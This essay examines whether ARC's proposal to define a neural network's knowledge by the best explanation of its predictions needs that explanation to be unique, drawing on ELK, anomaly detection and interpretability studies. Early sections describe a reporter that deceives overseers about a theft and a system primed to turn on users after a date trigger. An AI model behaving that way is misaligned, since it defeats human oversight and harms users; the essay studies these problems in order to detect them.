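# Whether defining what a neural network knows by the best explanation of its predictions requires that explanation to be unique

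## Knowledge, explanation and the assumption of a single best explanation

A neural network that predicts something well often has to work out facts that never appear in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the network to report those facts truthfully, including when nobody can check the answer. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment.

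In their example, an AI system operates the many actuators of a vault that holds a diamond. Part of the system, a network called the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will show next. The system searches through action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with a camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good as if the diamond had never moved.

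But the predictor had to take the swap into account somewhere to get that footage right. One could therefore add a second output, a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People can train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to label with confidence, but two quite different reporters would do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator. It converts the predictor's own representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at each position in space, the translator finds the position that holds the diamond and answers from that. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe. The two give the same answers on easy cases, but when a theft would fool the viewer, the direct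 translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

The makers of such a system need an account of what the predictor knows before they can say that the second answer hides anything. The robber may have fooled the predictor too, in which case the wrong answer is a mistake and hides nothing. Christiano and colleagues also use the word "know" in their goal, counting a solution as successful only if the trained model never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer.

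### Seven criteria and no definition

Christiano and colleagues list seven features that together would strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. They do not claim to have a formal definition of knowledge.

Suppose the model answers that the diamond is still in the vault when it is not. For the model to count as knowing that the diamond is gone, several criteria must be met. The question must be unambiguously about something in the world, and its two possible answers must be very different. The diamond's presence must have observable effects that people roughly understand. The model must understand how people talk about such things well enough to answer correctly wherever people could settle the matter themselves. The remaining criteria concern the model's computation. The diamond's location must affect which predictions get a low loss (the error score that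 training minimises). Some feature of the computation must correlate robustly with that location, and this correlation must help cause the model's low loss. Finally, because of that same feature, the model's predictions on this input must score much better in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than they would if it were still there.

These criteria do not amount to a test. Christiano and colleagues offer them as strong evidence rather than necessary conditions, do not know how to check them for an arbitrary model, and leave the final decision to human judgment. They defend this approach by arguing that every training method proposed so far fails in some case where nobody would dispute that the model knew. That seems fair if the aim is to rule out bad training methods. It helps less in judging a particular network, because the cases that need judging are mostly the ones where people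 would dispute whether the model knew.

### Knowledge as what the best explanation supports

Requiring that some feature of the computation be a cause of the low loss is close to requiring an explanation of what in the network produces the predictions and how. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were more excited about this approach than any other, though they admitted that it was vague. By late 2022, ARC was working on almost nothing else, according to its article *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

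ARC wants a mechanistic explanation of a network's predictions, an account of how these weights, run on these inputs, produce this pattern in the outputs. A different kind of explanation is that a network predicts stable diamonds because it learned from a world in which diamonds are stable. ARC calls this the teleological explanation and sets it aside, since the weights alone, whatever their history, determine what the network does. Nobody expects a proof for a large network, so ARC hopes for a heuristic argument, a looser kind of reasoning that presumes quantities are independent until someone shows a connection between them, and that further considerations can overturn. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this kind of explanation as a mathematical object rather than a description in English.

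Mark Xu, interviewed by Filan (2023), gave an example of what such an argument has to contain. A system checks the date every day and will turn against its users from day 50 onwards, but training ran only to day 40. Anyone who inspects the system will find the check and ask why the system never did any harm in training, so the argument for its good behaviour has to include the fact that the date was always below 50 then. Xu also tied what a system "knew" to the reasoning it used, so it knew that people were dead if it reached its result by reasoning that involved killing them.

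In its simplest form, the proposal is that a predictor knows a fact on an input when the best explanation of its predictions supports that fact on that input. An explanation supports a fact when it has a part that stands for the fact and indicates, on that input, that the fact holds. Choosing the best explanation requires a way to score explanations, and ARC so far has only an informal candidate.

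In the diamond example, suppose the predictor models the world in terms of light and atoms. The behaviour to explain is that the diamond looks the same from one frame of predicted video to the next. On most inputs, the explanation is that the arrangement of atoms does not change, so the light reflecting off it and the resulting image do not change either. One part of this explanation represents the diamond staying where it was. On another input, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The arrangement of atoms changes, but the predicted image stays the same because the robber noted how the diamond looked and made an object that reflects light in the same way. An explanation that covers this input needs a part that represents the swap, and on this input that part indicates that a swap took place. So by the definition, the predictor knows that the diamond is gone, regardless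 of what the footage shows or what a reporter answers.

ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would not change this. Atoms ordinarily stay in place because their arrangement can withstand small disturbances, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance so that everything would look the same afterwards.

ARC conceded in 2022 that it had no adequate notion of explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former ARC researcher, calls the standard for explaining a model's behaviour sufficiently well "a little fuzzy" and adds that nobody has anything close to a working algorithm for the general case. In the comments on Paul Christiano's AI Alignment Forum post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (paulfchristiano, 2022), Ramana Kumar objected that the approach was unfalsifiable. He thought it seemed to simply define "the predictor knows P" to mean that there is a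 mechanistic explanation of the outputs which starts from P in the predictor's model of the world. Christiano disagreed, replying that one can look for cases where a model intuitively knows the difference between two mechanisms but no heuristic argument separates them. His own claim was that if every small heuristic argument that explains the training behaviour also applies to the new input, then the model does not know that anything odd is going on.

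Kumar wrote "there is a" explanation and Christiano wrote "every" argument, while the post under discussion uses the phrase "the normal reason". These wordings set three different conditions, which agree only when there is exactly one explanation.

### What "the best explanation" assumes

Bertrand Russell analysed phrases of this kind in "On Denoting" (1905). On his account, "the present King of France is bald" makes three claims: that there is at least one present King of France, that there is at most one, and that whoever is King of France is bald. If any of the three fails, the sentence is false. Treated in the same way, the definition of knowledge becomes

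K(p, x) ⇔ ∃e [ Best(e) ∧ ∀f ( Best(f) → f = e ) ∧ S(e, p, x) ]

Here K(p, x) means that the predictor knows fact p on input x, e and f range over explanations of its predictions, Best(e) means that no explanation scores higher than e, and S(e, p, x) means that e supports p on x. The first clause inside the brackets, with the "there is" before it, is the existence claim, and the middle clause is the uniqueness claim.

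There could be no best explanation if some behaviours have no explanation at all. In an overview of its research, ARC calls the requirement that every possible behaviour be explainable the "no-coincidence principle", and grants that counterexamples could be an obstacle to its approach. It also mentions weights that may have no explanation beyond being tuned to match some empirical average, such as the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. A degenerate explanation is always available, which Christiano and colleagues describe as "just because". It consists of running the whole computation on many inputs and observing that the pattern holds, but it has no parts that stand for diamonds or robbers, so it supports no facts about them. There could also be no best explanation for a purely mathematical reason, if every explanation has a slightly better one after it.

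Under the no-coincidence principle, every behaviour has an explanation, but it may have more than one.

Uniqueness fails only when two different explanations of the same behaviour of the same weights are equally good. It does not fail when two predictors predict the same footage in different ways, one with a built-in notion of lasting objects and the other with detailed physics, because each predictor has its own explanation. Nor does it fail when one explanation includes many mechanisms. ARC imagines a thousand separate heuristics that all help to account for steady images, and a single explanation would include them all.

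Suppose two explanations of the predictor's output in the robbery case tie for the highest score. Explanation e₁ includes a group of activations (the values that the network computes on the way to its output) that stand for the swap. Explanation e₂ groups the same activations differently, derives the steady image by copying the earlier frames forward, and has no part that stands for a swap. Both have a part that stands for the camera being switched on. Russell's middle clause is then false, so K(p, x) is false for every p. The predictor does not know that the diamond is gone, and it does not know that the camera is on, although both explanations support the claim that it is on. Someone reassured by the sentence "the predictor does not know of any theft" would be badly misled, because the sentence is true only because nothing fits the description "the best explanation". P. F. Strawson argued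 against Russell in 1950 that a sentence whose description fits nothing is neither true nor false. On his view, a tie would give no verdict on what the predictor knows, which is hardly more useful for protecting the diamond.

Preferring the simplest explanation might restore uniqueness, but two explanations can be equally simple. ARC at first hoped that the simplest argument for a behaviour would pick out the right mechanism. *Finding gliders in the game of life* reports that this approach works better than other ways of favouring an honest reporter, but that ARC does not think it always works and no longer concentrates on it.

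### Three rules for a tie

The alternative is to accept that there may be several explanations and state what follows from them. Let T be the set of tied explanations of the predictor's behaviour, meaning those that match the best score or fall within a stated tolerance of it. K and S keep their meanings, and a subscript on K marks the rule.

The every-explanation rule attributes knowledge of a fact only if all tied explanations support it:

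K∀(p, x) ⇔ T ≠ ∅ ∧ ∀e ∈ T : S(e, p, x)

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, so the first condition requires at least one explanation. Without this condition, a predictor whose behaviour had no explanation would count as knowing every fact, because it is trivially true that all members of an empty set support any given fact. The rule does not require the explanation to be unique. Under this rule, the predictor in the robbery example knows that the camera is on but does not know that the diamond is gone.

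The any-explanation rule attributes knowledge of a fact if at least one tied explanation supports it:

K∃(p, x) ⇔ ∃e ∈ T : S(e, p, x)

No separate condition on T is needed here, because an empty set has no member to support anything. In the robbery example, the predictor now knows both facts, though e₁ alone supports the theft. When T has exactly one member, both rules give the same results as the original definition.

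The test against a reference explanation works differently. One fixes a single explanation r of the behaviour on trusted inputs, where people are confident that nobody tampered with anything, and compares each new input with it:

F(x) ⇔ B(x) ∧ ¬C(r, x)

F(x) means that the test flags input x, B(x) that the predictor shows the familiar behaviour on x, and C(r, x) that r captures this instance of the behaviour, meaning that the mechanisms named in r produced it. ARC's glider example illustrates capturing. The game of life is a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across it. Two sensors lie on a diagonal, and the second often fires 100 steps after the first. The explanation is that a glider sometimes forms by chance, meets nothing in its way and passes both sensors. One can test whether this explanation captures a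 particular double firing by checking that the five cells appeared and the path was clear. If either condition fails, the cause was coincidence or some other mechanism.

In the vault example, r would explain the steady image by a stable arrangement of atoms, and the test would flag the robbery because no such arrangement produced the image. The formula contains no p. A flag means that the familiar footage came about for an unfamiliar reason, but it leaves open whether the robber used a fake diamond or tampered with the camera. ARC's full anomaly detection procedure also considers sub-explanations of r, which include some of its mechanisms and leave out the others. The test requires r to exist, but not to be the only explanation that someone could have chosen.

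## Deciding when two explanations are equally good and when they really differ

The every-explanation rule and the any-explanation rule both start from T, the set of tied explanations, which depends on two choices. The first is the standard for scoring explanations, since two explanations of the diamond predictor can tie under one standard and score far apart under another. The second is which differences between explanations matter, since two that look different may be the same explanation in different notations.

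### Four standards for a good explanation

ARC's heuristic arguments rest on what Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence. Unless someone has pointed out a connection between two quantities, one estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] E[Y]

A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so there should be roughly N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for pairs that differ by 1, which has to be revised because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. An explanation of a network's behaviour would describe many such connections between the network's activations. A program called the heuristic estimator would use the explanation to estimate the behaviour.

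The explanation with the most accurate estimate may not be the best one, since Christiano and colleagues expect that a valid argument will sometimes make an estimate worse. For instance, if two correlations cancel out, pointing out only one of them moves the estimate away from the truth. Christiano and colleagues also list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and know of no estimator that has them all.

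In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the network's own parameters, that lets an estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same time:

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M])² ≤ ε² Var[M]

G is the estimate, θ the network's parameters, π the explanation and M the network's output on a random input. The right-hand side is the squared error expected from averaging 1/ε² samples. An explanation could meet this condition by containing the answer, so ARC's final version requires accurate estimates on average over randomly chosen questions about the same network. Many explanations of a network may meet the condition, and the condition does not rank them.

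The strongest result so far hardly tests this part of the proposal. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated the average output of simple networks with random weights by calculating approximately how activations are distributed at each layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But a random network has no learned structure, so the explanation can be empty. An ARC researcher wrote in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that, for a trained network with a trillion parameters, the hope is to find a single explanation of about the same size that helps to answer typical questions about it. "Single" here means that one explanation serves many questions,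 and another might serve them equally well. *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes the programme as two bets, that good explanations exist and that finding them is tractable, neither of which requires an explanation to be unique.

ARC has also named causal scrubbing as a plausible way to define explanation. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tests an explanation by intervening on the network. Suppose a network takes three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results and part C is irrelevant. If this is right, one can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. One can also take C's activation from any input. Causal scrubbing makes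 as many of the permitted replacements as it can, at random, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Redwood Research tested explanations of a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. An explanation with three claims preserved 72% of the network's performance, while versions with only two of the claims preserved 88% and 84%. More specific explanations tend to score lower because they permit more replacements. An explanation that permits no replacements preserves 100% of the performance but explains nothing, so identifying the best explanation also requires a separate measure of how specific each one is.

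Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the group to abandon interpretability research within months. He said there had been little follow-up, and he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size. Another commenter pointed to several successful uses, all on toy or tiny models.

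Causal abstraction also relies on interventions, but it starts from a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks. One proposes an algorithm with named variables and a mapping τ from groups of activations to the values of those variables. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, require the mapping to be consistent:

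τ(N(h)) = A(τ(h))

Here h is a set of activations, N is a step of the network's computation, and A is the matching step of the algorithm. Running the network's step and then translating the result should give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm's step.

The mapping should also hold when someone changes the network's activations. In the example with three numbers, the answer for (5, 0, 7) is yes. If one replaces A's activation with the one from a run on (1, 0, 4), the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to no. Intervention interchange accuracy measures how closely the network's outputs match the algorithm's after such swaps, and a perfect score is 1.

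A search procedure can now look for the mapping automatically, but someone still has to think of the algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues know of no systematic way to choose which algorithms to try. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the actual causal structure. In practice, then, the best explanation is the best one tested so far. In November 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* still found no general logic for getting from experimental results to formal claims about mechanisms.

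The last standard, shortest description, counts the bits needed to state an explanation and adds the bits needed to specify the behaviour once one has the explanation. ARC calls its version surprise accounting, and illustrates it with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs:

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the behaviour | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
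| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation accounts for everything because it shows that one half of the circuit computes the negation of the other, and either a statement or its negation must be true.

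ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says compression is the current best guess about how to communicate a network's structure. It draws on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, and on sophistication, which counts only the part of a description that captures regularities, not the random remainder. It also says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

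Shortness is a questionable guide to what a model knows. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, describes a hypothetical model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but knows no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better by most intuitive measures. If it counted as the best explanation, the definition would imply that the model knows about gravity. The score therefore has to reward compression that the network itself performs, not compression that only the person explaining it has found.

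### Exact ties, near ties and the choice of language

Some ties follow from symmetry. Suppose two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights. Let σ be the operation that swaps them, and let σ(e) be explanation e with the two names exchanged. The swap leaves the network unchanged, so any score that ignores the neurons' names must satisfy

score(σ(e)) = score(e)

If a best explanation e mentions only one of the two neurons, swapping their names gives a different best explanation, σ(e). A score that favoured explanations mentioning both neurons could avoid this particular tie, because swapping the names in such an explanation leaves it unchanged.

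Other exact ties come from the data. Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated on the inputs it uses, because both permit the same replacements. In the diamond example, the trusted inputs are ones where the diamond is in the vault exactly when a person watching the footage would believe it is. An explanation in which a group of activations represents the diamond's presence will therefore score the same as one in which that group represents the viewer's belief. Only inputs where the viewer would be wrong about the diamond could break the tie, and people find those inputs hard to label.

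Two explanations that offer no insight can also tie exactly on description length. An empty explanation takes 0 bits and leaves 256 bits of the circuit's behaviour to specify, while a table listing all 256 outputs takes 256 bits and leaves none, so both total 256 bits.

Near ties are more common, because most scores are estimates. Suppose one measures intervention interchange accuracy with 1,000 random swaps, each of which either matches or does not, and gets 0.90. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000), or about 0.01, so a rival at 0.91 is not clearly better. One therefore needs a tolerance δ. If higher scores are better,

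T = { e : score(e) ≥ best score − δ }

The tolerance has to be measured from the best score, not between pairs of explanations. If three explanations score 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89 and the tolerance is 0.01, comparing them in pairs ties the first with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. If the tolerance is measured from the best score, T contains the first two. A larger tolerance can only add explanations to T. The every-explanation rule may then attribute fewer facts to the network and the any-explanation rule may attribute more, although the network has not changed.

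With description length, there is a further source of near ties, the language in which one writes the explanations. Let K_U(e) be the length of the shortest program that outputs explanation e in programming language U, and K_V(e) the length in language V. The invariance theorem of Kolmogorov complexity states that, for every e,

|K_U(e) − K_V(e)| ≤ c

The constant c depends on the two languages but not on e. Roughly, it is the length of a program that translates between them. Now suppose that e₁ is shorter than e₂ by d bits in U. In V, the worst case is that e₁ gains c bits and e₂ loses c bits:

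K_V(e₂) − K_V(e₁) ≥ d − 2c

The order is certain to stay the same only if d is greater than 2c. In the circuit example, the second and third explanations differ by 0.08 bits, so a language that needed one more bit to describe the pattern of NOT gates would reverse their order. The full explanation leads by 84 bits, so it stays first under any change of language with c below 42.

The theorem is most useful when two explanations differ greatly in length, but in those cases there was already little doubt about which was better. It can't decide between explanations of similar length. No tolerance is large enough for every language, because someone can always design a language in which their favourite explanation takes one bit to write. One therefore has to fix the language, or a small family of languages, before scoring any explanations. This makes the ranking definite, though another reasonable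 choice of language might have produced a different ranking.

### Two scales or two conflicting accounts

Some ties are harmless. The philosopher Donald Davidson studied how an interpreter could work out what a speaker believes and means from the speaker's behaviour. He accepted that more than one interpretation could fit all the evidence, and compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. The numbers differ, but a formula connects them:

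F = 1.8 C + 32

Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius or 32 degrees Fahrenheit, and both numbers are correct. Some statements do depend on the scale, however. If the temperature is 10 degrees Celsius one day and 20 the next, the number doubles, but in Fahrenheit it rises only from 50 to 68. The second day is warmer on either scale, so that is a fact about the weather, but it is "twice as warm" only in Celsius.

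W. V. Quine made a stronger claim in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist translating an unknown language using only what its speakers do and say. When a rabbit runs past, they say "gavagai". The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", and adjust the rest of the translation to fit. That difference resembles the one between Davidson's temperature scales, because a rabbit is present exactly when its undetached parts are. But Quine also held that two complete translation manuals could fit all the speakers' behaviour and still translate the same sentence into English sentences that are not even loosely equivalent. No formula would then convert one manual into the other. Quine never produced two such manuals in full, and philosophers still dispute whether they are possible.

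Researchers studying a neural network have more evidence than Quine's linguist had, because they can read and change every activation. Even so, in small trained networks, Méloux and colleagues found equally good explanations that they count as incompatible. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose either different algorithms or the same algorithm in different places.

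This definition is too broad for attributing knowledge. Suppose two explanations contain the same algorithm, with a variable that stands for the diamond, but locate that variable in different groups of neurons. If both mappings are consistent, the variable has the same value under both whenever the network runs normally. The explanations then agree about whether the diamond is in the vault, but disagree about which neurons to alter to change the output. Explanations with different algorithms may disagree about whether the diamond is there. The title of a 2026 paper, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, points to the related problem of deciding when interpretations of different networks are equivalent.

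Two explanations can also differ in their level of detail. One might describe the diamond predictor's computation in terms of light and atoms, and another in terms of solid objects that stay where they are. Both can be right about the same predictor, because an object is an arrangement of atoms. Méloux and colleagues cite the view in philosophy of science that explanations with different goals or simplifications can coexist without conflict. They keep the goals and simplifications the same to find explanations that do conflict.

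We can work out from the positions of the atoms whether the diamond is in the vault, but knowing that the diamond is in the vault doesn't tell us the position of any particular atom. The object-level account leaves out individual atoms without contradicting the physical account. Applied mechanically, the every-explanation rule would count this omission as a failure to support facts about individual atoms, implying that the predictor knows nothing about them. It makes sense to excuse such omissions when one account is a summary of the other.

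That excuse would not apply to the tie in the robbery example. Since e₂ is not a summary of e₁, its omission of the swap is a real difference between the two accounts of how the predictor works.

Philosophers have recently begun to apply this tradition of interpretation to AI systems. In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to describe a system's mechanisms in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside. The central challenge he sets is thought logging, which means building a tool that records a system's relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He distinguishes this from finding concepts. Researchers can find a feature that becomes active whenever a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge without learning what, if anything, the model believes about the bridge. The definition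 of "supports" used here makes the same distinction.

In "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that an internal representation counts as a belief if it is accurate, is coherent, works uniformly across topics, and plays a part in producing the model's output. These conditions would rule out many spurious candidates, but two different representations could still meet all four. A log of the model's thoughts would then have two versions. It would matter whether these versions stated the same facts in different terms, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do, or conflicted despite fitting the same evidence, as Quine's rival translation manuals do.

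### Uniqueness up to translation

The harmless cases suggest a weaker requirement than a unique best explanation. A translation between explanations e and f pairs each claim expressible in e with one expressible in f, and vice versa, so that on every input a claim holds according to e exactly when the paired claim holds according to f. We write e ~ f when such a translation exists. A fact p survives the translation if the translation pairs the claim that stands for p in e with the claim that stands for p in f, or if neither explanation contains such a claim.

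The original definition required every best explanation to be identical to e. One can replace identity with translation:

K~(p, x) ⇔ ∃e [ Best(e) ∧ ∀f ( Best(f) → f ~ e ) ∧ S(e, p, x) ]

Suppose that T contains just the best explanations, that it is not empty, that all its members translate into one another, and that p survives these translations. Take any e in T. For every other f in T,

S(f, p, x) ⇔ S(e, p, x)

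Either all tied explanations support p on x, then, or none does. If all do, the every-explanation rule and the any-explanation rule both attribute knowledge of p, and so does K~. If none does, all three withhold it:

K∀(p, x) ⇔ K~(p, x) ⇔ K∃(p, x)

So for any fact that translation preserves, the definition only requires the explanation to be unique up to translation. The same argument works when T includes near ties, as long as they translate into one another too.

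Suppose one explanation records the diamond's position as distances along three axes, and another records it as a distance and two angles from the centre of the vault. Either description can be converted into the other using geometry. Both explanations therefore agree on whether the diamond is inside the vault. They can disagree on whether the first stored number is greater than 2, because that number means something different in each, so one would not want to credit the predictor with knowing this as a fact about the diamond.

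The proof is short because it assumes most of what it needs. In particular, we have to decide what counts as an acceptable translation before looking at the verdicts. If we allowed any pairing, however contrived, we could match claims about quite different things, and the same freedom could make it too easy to attribute knowledge to a network under the any-explanation rule. Requiring the translation to be a short program rules out the worst cases, but "short" again depends on a language and a cut-off.

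Tied explanations can also settle whether the network knows a particular fact without being translations of each other, since two that conflict about the theft can still agree about the camera. A translation guarantees agreement on every input it covers, including inputs nobody has examined. Without a translation, one has to compare the tied explanations fact by fact and input by input.

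## Finding the rival explanations of a trained network

Applying either rule requires first finding the explanations in T. A large network has far too many candidate explanations to test them all, so Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1.

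One of the two search strategies, called where-then-what, begins with a circuit, a part of the network that contains at least one path from the inputs to the output. Researchers delete everything outside the circuit and run what remains. The circuit error is the share of test inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's, and a perfect circuit has an error of 0. Researchers then go through the circuit layer by layer, looking for a logic gate that matches each neuron. A gate matches if some cut-off on the neuron's activation separates the cases where the gate outputs 1 from those where it outputs 0.

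What-then-where works in the opposite order. One writes down an algorithm for XOR, then looks for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. One scores each placement by intervention interchange accuracy, which is based on swapping activations between runs. XOR has so few inputs that one can test every possible swap instead of a sample.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also started with algorithms and looked for where in the network each one fitted. They tried only two, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements. Under the researchers' definition, most of these explanations are incompatible because they differ in the algorithm or in its location.

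As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

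### How much the rivals disagree about

These totals exaggerate the problem for a definition of knowledge. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network, and readers can check by hand how the interpretations differ.

One neuron in the circuit's first layer is most active when both bits are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. An activation above a low cut-off means "the bits are not both on", and one above a high cut-off means "neither bit is on". The other first-layer neuron can also be given either cut-off, but in every interpretation one neuron has the low cut-off and the other has the high one.

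Many of the 24 interpretations differ only in wording. For example, one labels a second-layer neuron "the bits are not both on, or neither bit is on", and another labels it "the bits are not both on". The two labels agree on all four possible inputs, because the bits are not both on whenever neither is on. Merging such duplicates leaves six interpretations. All six have parts for the same three facts: whether both bits are on, whether at least one is on, and whether the bits differ. A part that stands for a fact can also be read as standing for its negation. The six interpretations differ only in which neurons they assign to each fact.

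So 24 explanations, most of them incompatible by the published definition, would lead to the same conclusion about every fact. The same is true of the algorithms that fit this network. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR, and all four that fit have parts for "both on" and "at least one on". The network's other 58 circuits may lead to different conclusions about some facts, but the number of rival explanations alone does not show how many facts are in dispute.

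### Silence and denial

Perfect explanations can also disagree about which facts the network represents. Take two ways of computing XOR from bits a and b:

Account 1: (a or b) and not (a and b)

Account 2: (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Account 1 is one of the four formulas that fitted the network just described, and account 2 is not. However, one can build a network by hand that both of them fit. Its first layer has neurons p, q and m, its second has r and s, and each neuron outputs 0 or 1:

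p = a ∧ ¬b, q = b ∧ ¬a, m = a ∧ b

r = p ∨ q ∨ m, s = m ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q

output = r ∧ ¬s

Account 1 places "a or b" in r and "a and b" in s. The output is always "r and not s", so it changes exactly as account 1 predicts when someone swaps in values from another run. Account 2 places its two intermediate values in p and q. Substituting the formulas for r and s into the last line gives

output = (p ∨ q ∨ m) ∧ (¬m ∨ p ∨ q) = p ∨ q

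This holds for any values of p, q and m, so every swap matches account 2 as well. Both accounts have an interchange accuracy of 1.

An explanation denies a fact on an input when it has a part that stands for the fact and indicates that the fact does not hold there. It is silent about a fact when it has no such part. When both bits are on, the two accounts compare as follows:

| Fact | Account 1 | Account 2 |
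|---|---|---|
| a is on | supports | supports |
| b is on | supports | supports |
| The bits differ | denies | denies |
| At least one bit is on | supports | silent |
| Both bits are on | supports | silent |
| Only a is on | silent | denies |
| Only b is on | silent | denies |

The definition requires an explanation to have a part for the fact itself. Account 2 has no part for both bits being on, so it doesn't support that fact, even though it supports each bit being on separately and the conclusion follows at once. If an explanation supported everything that follows from what its parts indicate, any explanation with parts for the inputs would support every fact that could be worked out from those inputs. The diamond predictor would then count as knowing about any theft that its data implied, whether or not it had worked that out.

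The two accounts do not directly contradict each other in any row. Every part is accurate, and because a fact either holds on an input or it doesn't, a direct contradiction requires at least one part to be wrong. During a robbery, for example, two explanations would contradict each other if one applied the label "the diamond is present" to a part that tracks the diamond and the other applied it to a part that tracks the viewer's belief. But requiring parts never to be wrong would be too strict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for something in a system to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and it can misrepresent the property.

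When an explanation doesn't address a question, the reason is often just that the explanation is incomplete. A longer account of the hand-built network could describe all five neurons and would support everything that either short account supports. It would not score higher on interchange accuracy, because both short accounts already have a perfect score. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. By that standard, account 2 would have to justify leaving out m, the neuron that detects when both bits are on.

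They also ask whether the explanation needs to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that makes this possible will do. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If uniqueness does matter, they doubt that preferring simpler explanations will secure it. That preference did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and it seems wrong to reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one extra node.

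The pragmatic answer does not extend to attributing knowledge. Accounts 1 and 2 predict every output of the hand-built network and the result of every swap on the neurons they name, but they differ on whether the network represents both bits being on.

### How freely an algorithm may map onto a network

In the XOR networks, each variable of an algorithm occupied particular neurons, but larger networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap the values of some coordinates between two runs, and transform the result back. The number of algorithms that fit the network depends on which transformations the researchers allow.

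Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if every reversible transformation is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, different inputs produce different activations in every layer, every layer has some activations that lead to each output, and the algorithm's steps can be matched to the network's layers in order. Roughly speaking, the transformation can then work like a lookup table. Because the activations identify the input, the transformation can look up what the algorithm would output after the swap and supply activations that produce that output. T would then contain every algorithm for the task, so it would reveal nothing about how this particular network works.

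They also tested whether such transformations can be learned in practice. In one task, a small network receives four groups of numbers and must decide whether the first two groups match each other if and only if the last two do. A natural algorithm for this task fitted the early layers well but the third layer much worse when the transformations were linear, and it fitted every layer almost perfectly when they were non-linear. Even in networks with random weights, interchange accuracy exceeded 80%.

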